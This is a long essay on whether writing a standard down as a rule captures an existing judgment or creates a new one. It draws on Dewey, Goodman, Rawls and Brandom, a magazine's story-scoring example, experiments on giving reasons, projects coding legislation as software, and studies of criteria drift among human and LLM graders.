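Carnap described formalising as a two-stage replacement in which people choose an exact concept and then start using it. Pragmatists, who explain ideas by what people do with them, think that using a concept also changes it. On their view, formalising a judgment changes the practice, but so does deciding a hard case or explaining a decision to a beginner, and standards ordinarily grow this way. A publisher who asks whether rule B captures the editor's standard or creates a new one has posed the choice badly, because anyone who applies a standard to new cases does some of each. How reassuring this is depends on what people do with the rule after adopting it.

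### Rules as tools

In *Logical Method and Law* (1924), the American philosopher John Dewey retells an old story about a layman whose new post in India required him to settle disputes. A lawyer friend advised him to trust his common sense and announce his decisions firmly, but never to give reasons, "for they will usually be wrong". Dewey accepts that people can decide well this way. He calls such decisions reasonable if they lead to good results, and reserves "reasoned" for decisions people reach by inquiry.

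Logicians traditionally modelled reasoning on the syllogism: all men are mortal, Socrates is a man, so Socrates is mortal. Dewey doesn't dispute the conclusion, but it wouldn't have helped the Athenians who tried Socrates. They had to decide whether he should die at a particular time and in a particular way, which doesn't follow from any general truth about mortality. Dewey thought a machine with a keyboard was the best way to draw a conclusion once people had their premises, and that the hard part was finding premises worth using. A lawyer starts with a confused situation and a conclusion that would suit the client, then looks for facts and rules together. Learning more of the law changes which facts seem important, and the facts in turn change which rules seem to apply.

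Dewey concluded that a general rule is a working hypothesis. It describes one way of treating differing cases for certain purposes, and people should test it by what happens when they use it. He said that even "All men are mortal" gets its practical force from the life-expectancy tables insurers use to set their rates.

Dewey's main example of a rule that outlived its purpose is freedom of contract. In the eighteenth century, industry needed to escape restrictions left over from feudal times, and judges developed principles of free contract and free use of property. People soon forgot the purpose of these principles and treated them as fixed truths, until they obstructed reform almost as much as the feudal rules had. The best-known case is *Lochner v. New York* (1905), in which the US Supreme Court struck down a law limiting bakery workers to sixty hours a week. Dewey doesn't name a case,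 but he quotes a line from Justice Holmes's dissent in *Lochner*: "General propositions do not decide concrete cases."

A defender of fixed rules could reply that people need to know in advance how a court will treat them. Dewey agrees, and wants rules to be as regular and definite as possible. But he thinks lawyers confuse this practical certainty with a theoretical kind, in which every decision follows necessarily from premises known beforehand. Nobody can have the theoretical kind, because lawmakers can't foresee every situation. Judges who pretend to have it make the law less predictable, since people in a new situation have to guess which old rule a court will choose. Shrewd people then act at the edge of what is legal and rely on clever lawyers to find a rule that lets them escape punishment.

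In *Theory of Valuation* (1939), Dewey extended this approach from rules to the ends that rules serve. He thought that people can't judge an end sensibly without considering what it would take to reach it and what else would result, although they often assume that they first decide what they want and then look for a way to get it. He borrowed a comic tale from the essayist Charles Lamb, in which people discover roast pork when a house burns down with pigs inside. They like the taste so much that they keep building houses, shutting pigs in them and burning them down. Dewey pointed out that this wouldn't be absurd if the value of an end had nothing to do with the means.

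He also discussed doctors, who develop their idea of health by finding out what troubles patients and what relieves it, rather than starting with a complete idea and applying it. They then use that idea to decide what to aim for with the next patient. An editor's idea of a good story could develop in the same way. On this view, a publisher who asks for a rule that serves the magazine's existing aims should expect to learn something about those aims from using the rule.

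### Adjusting rules and cases to each other

The philosopher Nelson Goodman described a related method in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). He argued that we justify the rules of logic and our particular inferences by bringing them into agreement with each other. We give up a rule if it would make us accept an inference we are unwilling to accept, and we give up an inference if it breaks a rule we are unwilling to change. This is circular, but Goodman thought the circle was virtuous and that no other justification was available.

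John Rawls applied the method to justice in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) and called the resulting agreement "reflective equilibrium". He started from considered judgments, leaving out those people make when they are upset, frightened or stand to gain from the answer. We look for principles that fit these judgments, and where the two conflict, we may revise either. Rawls contrasted this with astronomy. If an accurate theory of the planets strikes us as ugly, we can't change how the planets move, but we may change a moral judgment once we see the principle behind it.

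A magazine that used this method would try rule B on old stories and compare its results with the editor's decisions. Some mismatches would convince the editor that the rule was wrong, and others that the editor had been tired that day. The publisher couldn't tell which from the mismatches alone, and so couldn't decide at the start to attribute them all to the rule or all to the editor.

People can still reach a bad equilibrium. Stephen Stich and Richard Nisbett objected in 1980 that many people accept the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a number on a die becomes more likely the longer it fails to come up, and would still accept it after thinking it over. A nineteenth-century logic textbook taught it. If agreement between rules and judgments were enough to justify an inference, the fallacy would be justified for these people. Dewey has a better answer to this than Goodman, because he also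 tests a rule by its results, and gamblers who rely on the fallacy gain nothing by it. A magazine's results are harder to judge, since somebody has to decide whether success means more subscribers or longer letters from fewer of them.

### Saying what people already do

Robert Brandom, an American philosopher who draws on Hegel and the pragmatists, explains why people would want to write a standard down. In *Articulating Reasons*, he describes making a practice explicit as turning something people can only do into something they can say. They can then use it as a reason for other things and be asked for reasons for it.

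One of Brandom's examples is the sentence "Bank employees are obliged to wear neckties." *Inferential Authority in Practical Reasoning* (Canale, 2025) explains that, on his account, a speaker uses the sentence to endorse a step in reasoning, from "I'm a bank employee going to work" to "I shall wear a necktie", rather than to express a desire or describe a special kind of fact. Suppose the staff had always taken that step and frowned at anyone who didn't, but nobody had ever stated the rule. A new clerk could only notice the frowns. Once a manager states the rule, the clerk can ask why the bank has it and whether it covers people who never meet a customer. If the manager has no good answer, the bank may drop the rule.

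People who state a reason can't control everything that follows from it. In *Reason, Genealogy, and the Hermeneutics of Magnanimity* (2012), Brandom gives the example of someone who claims that a coin is copper. The claim commits the speaker to holding that the coin melts at 1,084°C and is not an electrical insulator, even if the speaker knows no metallurgy. The speaker chooses whether to make the claim, but other people, including experts, hold the speaker to what it implies.

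Brandom thinks that nobody can be bound by a standard without such a division of labour. If the editor alone decided what the magazine's standard required, and could never be wrong about it, the editor would not be following a standard. Somebody else has to be able to object that the editor has misapplied it. This extends the earlier argument that a person considered alone can't mean plus rather than quus.

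It also explains his disagreement with Carnap. In *Some Pragmatist Themes in Hegel's Idealism* (1999), Brandom contrasts Carnap, who wanted people to fix meanings before deciding what to believe, with W. V. Quine, who thought that speakers of a natural language settle both at once by using it. Brandom reads Hegel as taking Quine's side. If this view is right, no editor finishes choosing a standard before applying it. Even a magazine that started with a written rule would settle part of the rule's meaning through its decisions.

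### The judge who answers to later judges

Brandom's model for this is the common law, the body of law that judges develop by deciding cases without a statute to interpret. He simplifies it on purpose:

1. A judge inherits a set of past cases in which earlier judges applied a legal concept, such as strict liability (responsibility for harm without fault), or refused to apply it.
2. The judge faces new facts that resemble some of these cases in some ways and others in other ways.
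3. The judge decides which resemblances matter and which cases count as precedents. An earlier decision may be set aside as a mistake if it clashes with the others.
4. The judge justifies the verdict by retelling the history of the chosen precedents so that they lead up to it.
5. Later judges do the same with this verdict. If they think the judge misread the history, the verdict has no authority as a precedent.

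Brandom admits that precedents would have no real authority if the present judge could always decide which of them to follow and how to interpret them. He answers that later judges hold the present judge to the tradition, and still later judges will hold them to it. Since there is no last judge, no judge's reading is final.

The 1916 decision of New York's highest court in *MacPherson v. Buick* illustrates the model. Donald MacPherson was injured when a wheel with defective wooden spokes collapsed on his new Buick. He had bought the car from a dealer, and a manufacturer normally owed a duty of care only to its own customers. The court had made exceptions for a mislabelled poison, and later for a badly built scaffold and a coffee urn that exploded. Judge Benjamin Cardozo found a wider principle in these cases, covering anything that would foreseeably endanger people if its maker was careless,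 and held Buick liable. He conceded that the scaffold and urn cases might have extended the poison case, but wrote, "If so, this court is committed to the extension." The chief judge dissented because he thought the court was going further than any earlier decision. Courts elsewhere gradually adopted Cardozo's principle, and lawyers could then describe the poison, scaffold and urn cases as steps towards it.

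The dissenter saw the court making law, while lawyers looking back could see it finding law that was already there. Brandom thinks both views are correct but incomplete. Seen from the moment of decision, a verdict changes the standard, because the earlier cases would also have allowed a different verdict. Seen from later on, the same verdict brings out a principle that the precedents already seemed to contain, because the later judge selects the precedents by their connection with that principle. The 2012 paper uses "determining" for both, since the word can mean finding out what something is or making it what it is.

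Brandom also quotes T. S. Eliot's remark that a new work of art slightly alters the whole order of earlier works. Editors will recognise this, because after they publish a new kind of story, some of the old ones look like its ancestors.

### The story rated 10 and 3

Suppose the magazine adopts rule B as a working hypothesis, and the rule rejects the story rated 10 for prose and 3 for originality. Dewey's method might go like this:

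1. The editor treats the question as open. The rule fits the four earlier stories, but none of them was much like this one.
2. The editor looks for premises, starting with why the magazine wants originality. Perhaps it is because readers lose interest in a story they feel they have read before. If so, exceptional prose might hold their interest even when the plot is familiar.
3. The editor considers what each decision would lead to. Publishing the story would encourage people to send more beautifully written stories with familiar plots. Rejecting it would discourage a very good stylist.
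4. The editor publishes it and writes down the reason. The publisher amends the rule to accept any story rated 10 for prose and at least 3 for originality.
5. The staff watch what happens. If readers are still writing in about the story six months later, they keep the exception. If forty imitations arrive and the editor finds them dull, they narrow it. The editor may also discover a love of style for its own sake, and then the magazine's aim will have changed along with its rule.

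On Brandom's account, the same decision is a precedent, and its meaning depends on how people use it. If the editor never holds a higher rating against a story, rejecting this one would have meant rejecting stories rated 10 and 2 or 9 and 3 too, because neither is better than this one in any respect. But accepting it doesn't decide any of the other pairs on which rules A and B disagree, so the staff have to look at the reason the editor gave.

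Suppose the editor's first reason is that prose this good can make up for any plot. An assistant asks whether the magazine would then publish a story rated 10 for prose and 0 for plot. The editor says no, and revises the reason to say that prose this good can make up for a familiar plot. A month later, the editor rejects a story rated 8 for prose and 4 for plot because its prose, though good, doesn't make up for the plot.

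| Prose, originality | Rule A | Original rule B | Magazine's decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 3 | 6.5, accept | 5.48, reject | accept |
| 8, 4 | 6.0, accept | 5.66, reject | reject |
| 10, 2 | 6.0, accept | 4.47, reject | none yet |
| 9, 3 | 6.0, accept | 5.20, reject | none yet |
| 7, 5 | 6.0, accept | 5.92, reject | none yet |

Neither of the original rules fits both decisions, but the amended rule B does. Ten years later, the editor's successor tells new staff that the magazine has always made room for great stylists, citing the story rated 10 and 3, and presents the amended rule as what the first editor had in mind all along. The assistant who was there remembers that nobody had thought of that rule until the story arrived.

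The order of the stories also mattered. If the story rated 8 and 4 had come first, the editor might have rejected it, reasoning that a weak plot ruins a story however good the prose. A month later, that reason would have counted against the story rated 10 and 3. If the editor had then rejected that story too, the original rule B would have fitted every decision, and the successor would be telling new staff that the magazine has always insisted on balance. Brandom accepts that such accidents shape the law, including the order in which two cases happen to reach the courts.

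This weakens the distinction between capturing and legislating but doesn't remove it. A rule that accepted the story rated 5 and 5 would have got the magazine's standard wrong, because the editor had already rejected that story and nobody wanted to reconsider. The pragmatists are right that most useful rules capture in some cases and legislate in others, and that a settled case can be reopened. But people can often say which of the two a particular part of a rule is doing at a given time.

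### Whether the winners write the history

The successor's account is suspiciously flattering, since it turns an accident of the post into a principle and the successor runs the magazine. Lawyers have long joked that a verdict depends on what the judge had for breakfast. A sceptic might similarly say that the precedents justify nothing, and that people with power will always find a history that leads to what they want.

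Brandom compares this suspicion with a young man's realisation that he is a Baptist only because everyone around him was, and that he would have been just as sure of Islam if he had grown up among Muslims. He replies that a decision with an accidental origin can still become part of a reasoned standard, because later judges can ask whether it fits the other cases and keep it only if it does. He also expects anyone who retells the history to admit that some decisions won't fit, and to leave it to successors to do better.

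In *A Spirit of Trust* (2019), Brandom extends the model from legal verdicts to human action in general, and asks us to interpret what other people have done according to a norm we can endorse ourselves. The philosopher Franz Knappik thinks this asks for too much charity. In *Brandom on Postmodern Ethical Life* (2020), he imagines a witness who sees one man apparently kill another and run off with his money. Nobody can endorse a plan to kill and rob someone, so a fully charitable witness would have to look for another explanation, such as a skilfully staged performance.

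Knappik uses Bayes's rule to show how badly this could go:

p(H|E) = p(E|H) × p(H) / p(E)

Here H is the hypothesis that the man is a murderer, and E is what the witness saw. If charity requires the witness to set p(H), the probability before seeing anything, to 0, then p(H|E) is also 0, however strong the evidence. Nobody could then recognise a murder or hold the murderer responsible. Under a milder form of charity, the witness would prefer the kinder explanation only when the evidence for both is equal. But powerful people can often make the evidence look equal. Knappik's examples include propaganda and the "civilising mission" that colonial powers claimed to have.

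The same could happen at the magazine if the first editor regularly published friends and a charitable successor described their stories as showing the magazine's taste for an intimate voice. The successor would then have made favouritism part of the standard.

Brandom allows that some deeds seem unforgivable, but Knappik replies that Brandom treats the failure to forgive them as partly the interpreter's own fault. The judge in the 1999 paper does not have to forgive earlier decisions, because that judge may declare one wrong and leave it out of the precedents. A publisher can therefore adopt the model of the judge without the demand for forgiveness, and the successor can say that the first editor was wrong to favour friends.

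Courts also preserve the losing side's case. Anyone can still read the dissent in *MacPherson*. Holmes lost in *Lochner*, but the Supreme Court abandoned that line of decisions in 1937, and most lawyers now think the majority was mistaken. A magazine usually returns rejected stories without keeping a record of them, so a later editor who wants to check the official history can read only the stories the first editor liked. The sceptic's complaint is much stronger against such an institution, but the magazine could weaken it by keeping a sample of rejected stories and the reasons for rejecting them.

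### People who are scored but never consulted

So far only editors and judges have revised the standard, but writers are subject to it too. A writer whose work is automatically rejected under rule B can't ask for a reason, and nobody at the magazine has to listen if the writer thinks the rule is foolish.

By Brandom's own account, this arrangement is flawed, because he thinks authority always comes with responsibility towards the people subject to it. He gives the example of a chess player who wants to count as good. The player may decide whom to regard as good players, and can set the standard low enough to include anyone who knows the rules or high enough to include only grandmasters. But the people chosen then have the authority to decide whether the first player is good.

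Common-law courts give the people they judge a real, though unequal, part in the process. A court decides a question only when somebody brings a case, and each side argues about which precedents matter. The loser can often appeal. But Dewey thought courts had made their rules of pleading rigid for their own convenience, leaving people who wanted a dispute settled to take their chances. He also warned that judges who stuck to old rules would end up in a "virtual alliance" with the entrenched interests those rules suited.

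A pragmatist can fairly reply that the objection is to bad institutions, not to the theory. But then the theory gives no reason to be reassured about the many scores that people can't challenge. How much of a say people should have depends on what is at stake and how easily they can go elsewhere. A writer can send a story to another magazine, and few people think contributors should vote on an editor's taste. A trainee doctor has much more to lose if a hospital refuses to let them work alone, and should at least get an answer from someone who can change the verdict or the rule.

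### A function that nobody reviews

Suppose the publisher adopts rule B permanently, and nobody may overrule or amend it. The rule matches the editor's verdict on every story for which the editor has one. In Brandom's model, past decisions have authority over the present because later judges ensure that people respect them, and those judges can also find them mistaken. Under the permanent rule, past decisions keep their authority, but nobody can find a mistake. If whatever the rule returns counts as right, on Brandom's account the magazine no longer has a genuine standard, and it is close to playing Hart's game of scorer's discretion.

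The rule agreed with the practice when the publisher installed it, but the practice also included the editor's ability to be surprised by a story and to argue about it with an assistant. On the pragmatist view, the standard existed partly through that ability, so even a perfect copy of the verdicts leaves out something that mattered to the standard. A defender of the simple view can again answer that this concerns only the standard's future. That is correct for settled cases, but for the story rated 10 and 3, the formula has fixed a verdict that nobody may reconsider.

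However, Canale points out that courts also make final rulings, which bind the parties even if they are mistaken, unless another authority overturns them. Legal systems have rules about who must give reasons, who may make the final decision, and how the argument between the parties begins and ends. The judges who apply these rules usually didn't make them. Canale argues that Brandom's model works only because of these institutional rules, so it can't explain how words get definite meanings outside institutions.

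That is a serious problem for a theory of language, but a magazine or a hospital is already an institution and can make such rules for itself. Canale's point also shows how finality can be harmless, since the verdict on one story can be final while the rule behind it remains open to change. The magazine can refuse to reconsider a story it returned in March and still decide in June that returning it was a mistake, so that the next story like it gets a different answer.

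Reviewing the function requires someone who has judged at least some of the stories independently of it. The power to switch it off is of little use if the staff have stopped reading stories without the score. Retraining a learned function every year on the magazine's latest decisions doesn't help either if the editors who made them were following the function, because the new version would mostly reproduce the old one's judgments.

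### When the reassurance holds

Pragmatists can reasonably say that a written rule is a normal part of a growing standard when four conditions hold:

- People know what the rule is for and can amend it when it serves that purpose badly.
- Someone who can still judge cases without the rule regularly reviews its verdicts, including its rejections.
- The institution keeps a record of its reasons, the cases it turned down and the arguments that lost.
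- The people whom the rule affects can challenge a verdict and get an answer from someone who can change it.

These conditions are a matter of degree, and a small magazine needs less elaborate procedures than a court. None requires the rule to be perfectly accurate. An imperfect rule that meets all four may be safer than a perfectly accurate one that meets none, because people will notice and discuss the imperfect rule's mistakes.

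The second condition is the easiest to lose without noticing, because an editor whose taste has come to follow the score will find nothing to correct in its results and will sincerely report that it works well. Even just trying to explain their reasons might lead an editor to start judging by the reasons they can put into words, and psychologists have tested whether this happens.

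## Experiments on spelling out a standard

In the best-known test, Wilson and Schooler's *Thinking too much* (1991), 49 college students rated five brands of strawberry jam that trained experts had already rated. Before rating the jams, half of the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each one, while the rest wrote about why they had chosen their main subject. *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, an MIT Press Reader extract from a book that is sceptical about unconscious thought, reports that the rankings of students who had written about their studies had a correlation of 0.55 with the experts' rankings, compared with 0.11 for those who had given reasons for their taste in jam.

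In a second study, Wilson and Schooler had 243 students choose between college courses. They asked some students to analyse their reasons and others to evaluate every attribute of every course. Both groups' choices agreed less with expert opinion (here, student evaluations of the courses) than a control group's did.

Wilson and Schooler suggest a different cause for each effect. People who look for reasons may settle on poor criteria and then judge by them. When people rate many attributes, their judgments become more moderate, so the options start to look alike. This second effect is also a concern for rubric designers, because an editor who fills in twenty boxes for every story may find it harder to tell the stories apart, even if nobody has asked for a reason.

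The difference between the jam groups suggests that giving reasons changed the ratings, but not that it made them worse, since a student can prefer a jam that experts dislike. The MIT Press Reader adds two doubts about what caused the change. The students' ratings closely matched the liking they had expressed in their reasons, perhaps because they wanted to look consistent. Most had also tasted all five jams before explaining any of them, so they were working from memory. Five early participants who gave reasons right after tasting each jam agreed with the experts more closely, but five people are too few to support a conclusion.

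### Posters people later regretted

Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993), in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, accepted that expert opinion was a questionable measure and used people's later satisfaction instead. They showed 43 women students five posters. Two were paintings by Monet and Van Gogh, and three were humorous, including a cat on a rope with the caption "Gimme a Break". About half of the students wrote reasons for liking or disliking each poster, and the others wrote about their studies and career plans. Each then chose a poster to take home while nobody was watching.

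Of the 21 students who had not given reasons, 20 took a painting, compared with 14 of the 22 who had. About three weeks later, an experimenter who didn't know each student's group reached 40 of them by phone. Those who had given reasons were less satisfied, judging by their answers to questions such as whether they had hung the poster up and what they would sell it for.

Wilson and colleagues think people adopt whatever attitude their reasons imply, and it is easier to say that a haystack is a boring subject than to say what is good about Monet's painting of one. After a few weeks, people go back to their usual way of looking at pictures and regret the choice. If so, giving reasons temporarily changed people's verdict but not their underlying standard, which would also count against the view that they had no settled standard.

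The satisfaction scores don't fit this explanation perfectly. Even among students who took a painting, those who had given reasons were less satisfied later, and regret over choosing a cat poster can't explain that. The groups were small, so the difference may be due to chance, or giving reasons may have spoiled some of the students' pleasure without changing their choice.

Experienced judges may be less easily affected by analysing their reasons. In earlier work that Wilson and colleagues describe, people who knew little about politics changed their political attitudes after analysing their reasons, whereas knowledgeable people did not. The knowledgeable people thought of reasons that were more consistent with one another. An editor with twenty years' practice is probably more like those knowledgeable people than like a student judging five jams.

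The broader claim that people decide better without conscious thought has not held up well. In one early experiment, 60 per cent of people who solved anagrams before choosing picked the best of four fictional cars, compared with 25 per cent of those who thought about the cars. The MIT Press Reader reports that a later experiment with almost 400 participants found no such advantage. In other studies, when researchers asked people how important each attribute was to them, most had chosen the option their ratings favoured, whether or not they had been distracted.

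That is some evidence that people can state what they judge by. But the experimenters had already described the cars as a list of features, such as mileage and cupholders, whereas jam tasters have to find the words themselves. *The Fewer Reasons, the More You Like It!*, a study of how people judge image quality, reports that explaining a choice seems to draw attention to less important attributes, while people who decide silently give more weight to the most important one. If editors do the same, a rule based on the verdicts they explained could give minor qualities too much weight.

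### Energy policy in West Germany

The students in these experiments gave reasons but did not see what result a formula would produce from them. *Eliciting Public Values for Complex Policy Decisions* (Keeney, von Winterfeldt and Eppel, 1990) describes two forums on long-term energy policy in which selected members of the West German public could compare their intuitive judgments with a formula's results. Participants gave those judgments and also stated their values formally, for use in a model that scores each option on several attributes. Experts supplied the facts.

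The intuitive and formal results conflicted substantially. Participants were eager to remove the inconsistencies and did so during the forums, tending towards more moderate policies. This shift does not show that they set aside their intuitions in favour of the model, because someone can reach a moderate policy either by abandoning an old favourite or by changing the weights until the model no longer produces an extreme recommendation.

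Either way, people ended with a standard that fitted their intuitions and stated values better, much as Goodman and Rawls recommended, rather than simply reporting one they had brought with them. But two forums can't show how much the model contributed. People who spend hours discussing energy with strangers may become more moderate without a model, and a forum that only discussed the policies would have been a useful comparison. Keeney and colleagues also found the method slow and expensive, and thought it would mainly suit small groups of opinion leaders and stakeholder representatives.

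The choice of criteria can also produce a stated standard that no one holds. *Structuring West Germany's energy objectives* (1987) describes interviews with leaders of nine organisations, including churches, trade unions, industry and a nature society. The researchers arranged each group's values in a hierarchy and then merged the hierarchies into one. They wanted a comprehensive and politically legitimate list, but such a list might not match the priorities of any of the nine organisations.

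### Turning copyright law into software

Governments have begun converting legislation into software that can work out what the law requires. In *Converting copyright legislation into machine-executable code* (2021), Witt, Huggins and colleagues tested how closely different people's versions would match. Three legally trained research assistants coded parts of Australia's Copyright Act. They had to define basic terms, such as "the work is a literary work", and combine them into if–then rules.

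In the first week they worked alone on exceptions to copyright, such as fair dealing for research or parody. Before the second week they met for two hours to agree on key terms, then worked separately on sections about what copyright covers and what infringes it.

*An Empirical Evaluation of a Coding Legislation Methodology* (2025) compares those results with a follow-up. Guido Governatori, one of Witt's co-authors, also worked on the follow-up. Eight law students in Dhaka, in two groups of four, learned a stricter method that included fixed patterns for naming terms, such as subject-predicate-object. They first coded some sections while the researchers monitored them, then coded others independently. The table shows how much the versions had in common. The adjusted figures exclude some superficial differences, such as two names for the same idea.

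| Coders | Terms | Terms, adjusted | Rules | Rules, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three assistants, no agreed terms | 4% | 40% | 0% | 17% |
| Three assistants, terms agreed first | 58% | 85% | 1% | 39% |
| Two student groups, monitored | 89% | 98% | 87% | 97% |
| Two student groups, independent | 47% | 58% | 18% | 38% |

The assistants' terms became more alike after the meeting, as expected, since they had agreed on them, but their rules still differed a good deal. The students' rules were almost identical while the researchers were watching, but the adjusted similarity fell to 38 per cent when the students worked independently, even though they had more practice by then. Both experiments were tiny, and each stage used different sections of the Act, some of which may just have been easier.

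Witt and colleagues give three explanations for the remaining differences between the assistants. Statutes are hard to interpret, people break them into larger or smaller pieces, and the programming language allows several ways of writing the same thing. Some differences are harmless, such as whether "If A or B, then C" is written as one rule or two. One assistant treated "research or study" as a single term and another separated them. Their versions could give the same verdicts, but users would have to answer different questions, and an Australian court has considered research and study separately. A larger difference concerns the Act's list of matters to which "regard shall be had" in deciding whether a use is fair. One assistant did not code these as obligations.

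*ICAIL 2021*, a blog post by someone who works on such software, objects that comparing people's code doesn't show whether the differences change how the code behaves. The post suggests giving coders an intended interpretation and testing whether their code produces the expected results. This is a better test of accuracy, because accuracy depends on the verdicts the code reaches rather than how it is worded.

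### Whether agreement finds the meaning

A method can also make everyone agree on a mistake. Under the Copyright Act, copyright in a work is a set of exclusive rights "unless the contrary intention appears". Drafters normally use this phrase so that a definition doesn't apply where an Act uses the word in another sense. But a worked example in *An Empirical Evaluation of a Coding Legislation Methodology* encodes it as a rule that copyright does not exist in the work if a contrary intention appears. Coders who copied the example would all encode the same rule, which isn't in the Act.

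Testing the code on cases can expose such errors. In *Explainability by design*, Cristani, Governatori and colleagues (2025) asked 14 people who had passed a trial task to code seven Italian legal texts. Participants then coded short scenarios about people in legal trouble, so that a computer could apply the coded law to them. If the computer's decision differs from the coder's own, the method requires someone to review the case without assuming that either is right. About 6 per cent of the scenarios contained errors, and Cristani and colleagues conclude that legal coding is reliable. They admit that the rate would probably have been higher if different people had coded the law and the scenarios.

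This reliability has limits. In one story, Mario kills his brother, who has abused him for years, by putting arsenic in his food. Under Italian law, homicide carries at least 21 years in prison, or life if the killer used poison or planned the crime. The coders reached contradictory conclusions. One argued that the abuse counted as provocation, which might offset the use of poison but probably not the planning. But in another story, everyone agreed that a woman who bought a set of knives, on condition that she could test them first, had made a contract of sale.

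Coders can use a protocol to find the meaning in the knife case because they already agree on the verdict and need only write rules that produce it. But if a protocol makes coders who disagree about Mario write the same rule, it has decided the question for them. The final code looks the same in both cases, so to tell them apart, researchers would have to record each coder's verdicts before introducing the protocol.

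The *ICAIL 2021* post goes further, arguing that an interpretation is authoritative only because people agree on it, and that courts only resolve disagreements. This is plausible for a provision that nobody disputes. But the people who have to agree include those the law governs, and three coders meeting for two hours can't agree on their behalf.

### Criteria that change during grading

Unlike the coders, who started from a published text, people who grade the output of language models often have to write their own criteria. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shankar and colleagues tested EvalGen, a tool that helps them do so. It suggests criteria and several ways of checking each one, either with a short program or with instructions to another model. The user grades a sample of outputs, and the tool selects the checks that best match those grades.

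In a qualitative study, Shankar and colleagues noticed that users needed criteria to grade outputs, but grading also helped them work out their criteria. They called this "criteria drift". Some criteria depended on the particular outputs a user had seen, so the user could not have written a complete rubric in advance. An editor, for example, might discover an objection to dream sequences only after reading several. The study doesn't show whether users were noticing standards they already had or acquiring new ones, because either would look like a change in the criteria.

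Later studies of grading suggest that a rubric's wording doesn't determine how people apply it. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people rated language-model answers over several rounds using written criteria. They confused correctness with depth or with being up to date, and relevance with agreement or consistency. They became more familiar with the criteria, but not necessarily more accurate. Some gave good marks alongside negative comments. A formula fitted to these marks would reflect how the evaluators judged rather than the rubric's criteria.

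Judges can also become stricter without any change in wording. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) analyses votes in which people compared the answers of two AI models and could say that both were bad. The share of votes saying so rose significantly for 17 of 18 models that had not changed, and the average rise across all 18 was 1.40 percentage points a month. Subtracting the trend in votes on other unchanged models reduced this average to 0.19 points. Most of the apparent decline in the models therefore came from a shift in the voting. Individual voters may have become harder to please, or more demanding people may have joined.

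*Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) applies a similar correction to individual judges. Scientists rated research ideas in two waves, with some control ideas appearing in both. If a scientist rated a control idea 5 the first time and 6 the second, the researchers would subtract 1 from that scientist's second-wave ratings of AI-generated ideas. This stops a change in the scientist's standard from looking like an improvement in the ideas. The researchers needed the correction because they had tuned an idea-generating system to the scientists' first-wave criteria, which could have changed by the second wave.

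Developers now also use rubrics to train language models, rewarding answers that score well. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) warns that the meaning of a criterion may shift during training although its text stays the same. It proposes measuring this as

drift = 1 − correlation(scores now, scores at the start)

where both sets of scores apply the same criterion to the same answers. Researchers have yet to validate the idea empirically, and the formula has a blind spot. If a grader becomes harsher and takes one point off every answer, the correlation is still 1 and the measured drift is 0. It would therefore miss a uniform rise in strictness, which is close to what the votes on unchanged models suggest.

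A model's verdicts may also depend little on the rubric. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested this on 1,000 health conversations by rewriting each criterion to mean the opposite while leaving the conversation and the answer unchanged. A judge that follows the criterion should reverse its verdict every time, but the language model Gemma did so in only 16.8 per cent of pairs and LLaMA in 32.2 per cent. Some of the reversed criteria may have been faulty, because another model wrote them, although the researchers checked them by hand. Stronger judges may also do better. Still, a developer who checked only the original verdicts might have found good agreement with the rubric and wrongly concluded that the judge was applying it.

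### Telling revealing from altering

Judging alone can change later judgments, so comparing an editor's verdicts before and after writing a rule would not be enough to show that the rule changed them. In *When Flexibility Is Stable*, Coppin, Delplanque and colleagues (2012) asked people to rate smells, choose one from each pair they had rated about equally, and then rate them all again. The choices shifted the ratings, and the effect lasted at least a week. In *I Choose, Therefore I Like*, 21 people rated a face more highly after choosing it as the one they preferred, but not after choosing it as the rounder one.

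Explaining a choice seems to affect preferences more than choosing alone does. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* compares how people later rated faces they had only chosen with how they rated faces whose choice they had also explained. Explaining strengthened the preference for the chosen face. When the experimenters misled people about which face they had chosen, explaining shifted their preference towards the face they wrongly believed they had picked. This is close to the experiment needed, but participants were judging which faces they liked rather than applying a practised standard, and they didn't have to write down a general rule.

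A fuller experiment could recruit 90 experienced fiction editors. Each would accept or reject the same 60 stories twice, a month apart, without giving reasons. The researchers would then divide the editors at random into three groups:

- Thirty write down their criteria, turn them into a scoring rule and revise it until they are satisfied.
- Thirty spend the same amount of time judging other stories without explaining anything.
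- Thirty study a rule written by another editor, to show whether any effect comes from stating one's own standard or just from having a rule in mind.

All of them would judge the original 60 stories again without a rule in front of them, and once more three months later.

The most informative stories are those that an editor judged the same way in both of the first two rounds. Suppose each editor has 50 of these. If the editors who only judged go on to reverse three of them on average, and those who wrote rules also reverse three, writing a rule has not noticeably altered their verdicts. A rule that matches those verdicts then describes a standard they already had. If the editors who wrote rules instead reverse nine, mostly in the direction of their own rules, writing accounts for about six of the reversals. These are unlikely to be corrections of random slips, because the editors had given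 the original verdict twice. If the difference has disappeared three months later, the change was temporary, as Wilson and colleagues believe it was with the posters.

The other ten stories need a different test. An editor who wavered over them may become consistent after writing a rule, but this would not show that the editor already held the judgment the rule expresses, since a gambler may also become consistent when an experimenter penalises preference reversals. The researchers could ask half of the rule-writing editors about prose first and the other half about originality first. If the order affects whether editors accept a story rated 10 for prose and 3 for originality, writing the rule has helped to create the verdict.

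An editor who reverses nine steady verdicts might say that writing the rule revealed nine old mistakes. The researchers could show the editor both verdicts on each story, without saying which came first, and ask which one the editor would defend after rereading the story. If the editor chooses the later verdicts, a defender of the simple view can fairly call the changes corrections. But the rule would still differ from the standard the editor applied to those stories before writing it.

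## Sentencing guidelines: one table, binding and then advisory

Nobody has run that experiment on editors, but American federal judges went through a less controlled version of it. From 1987 to 2005, they had to sentence offenders within ranges set by a table. In *United States v. Booker* (2005), the Supreme Court made the table advisory, and judges kept using it. The table stayed much the same but had less authority, so comparing the two periods can help show whether a practice changes because of a formula or because of the authority people give it.

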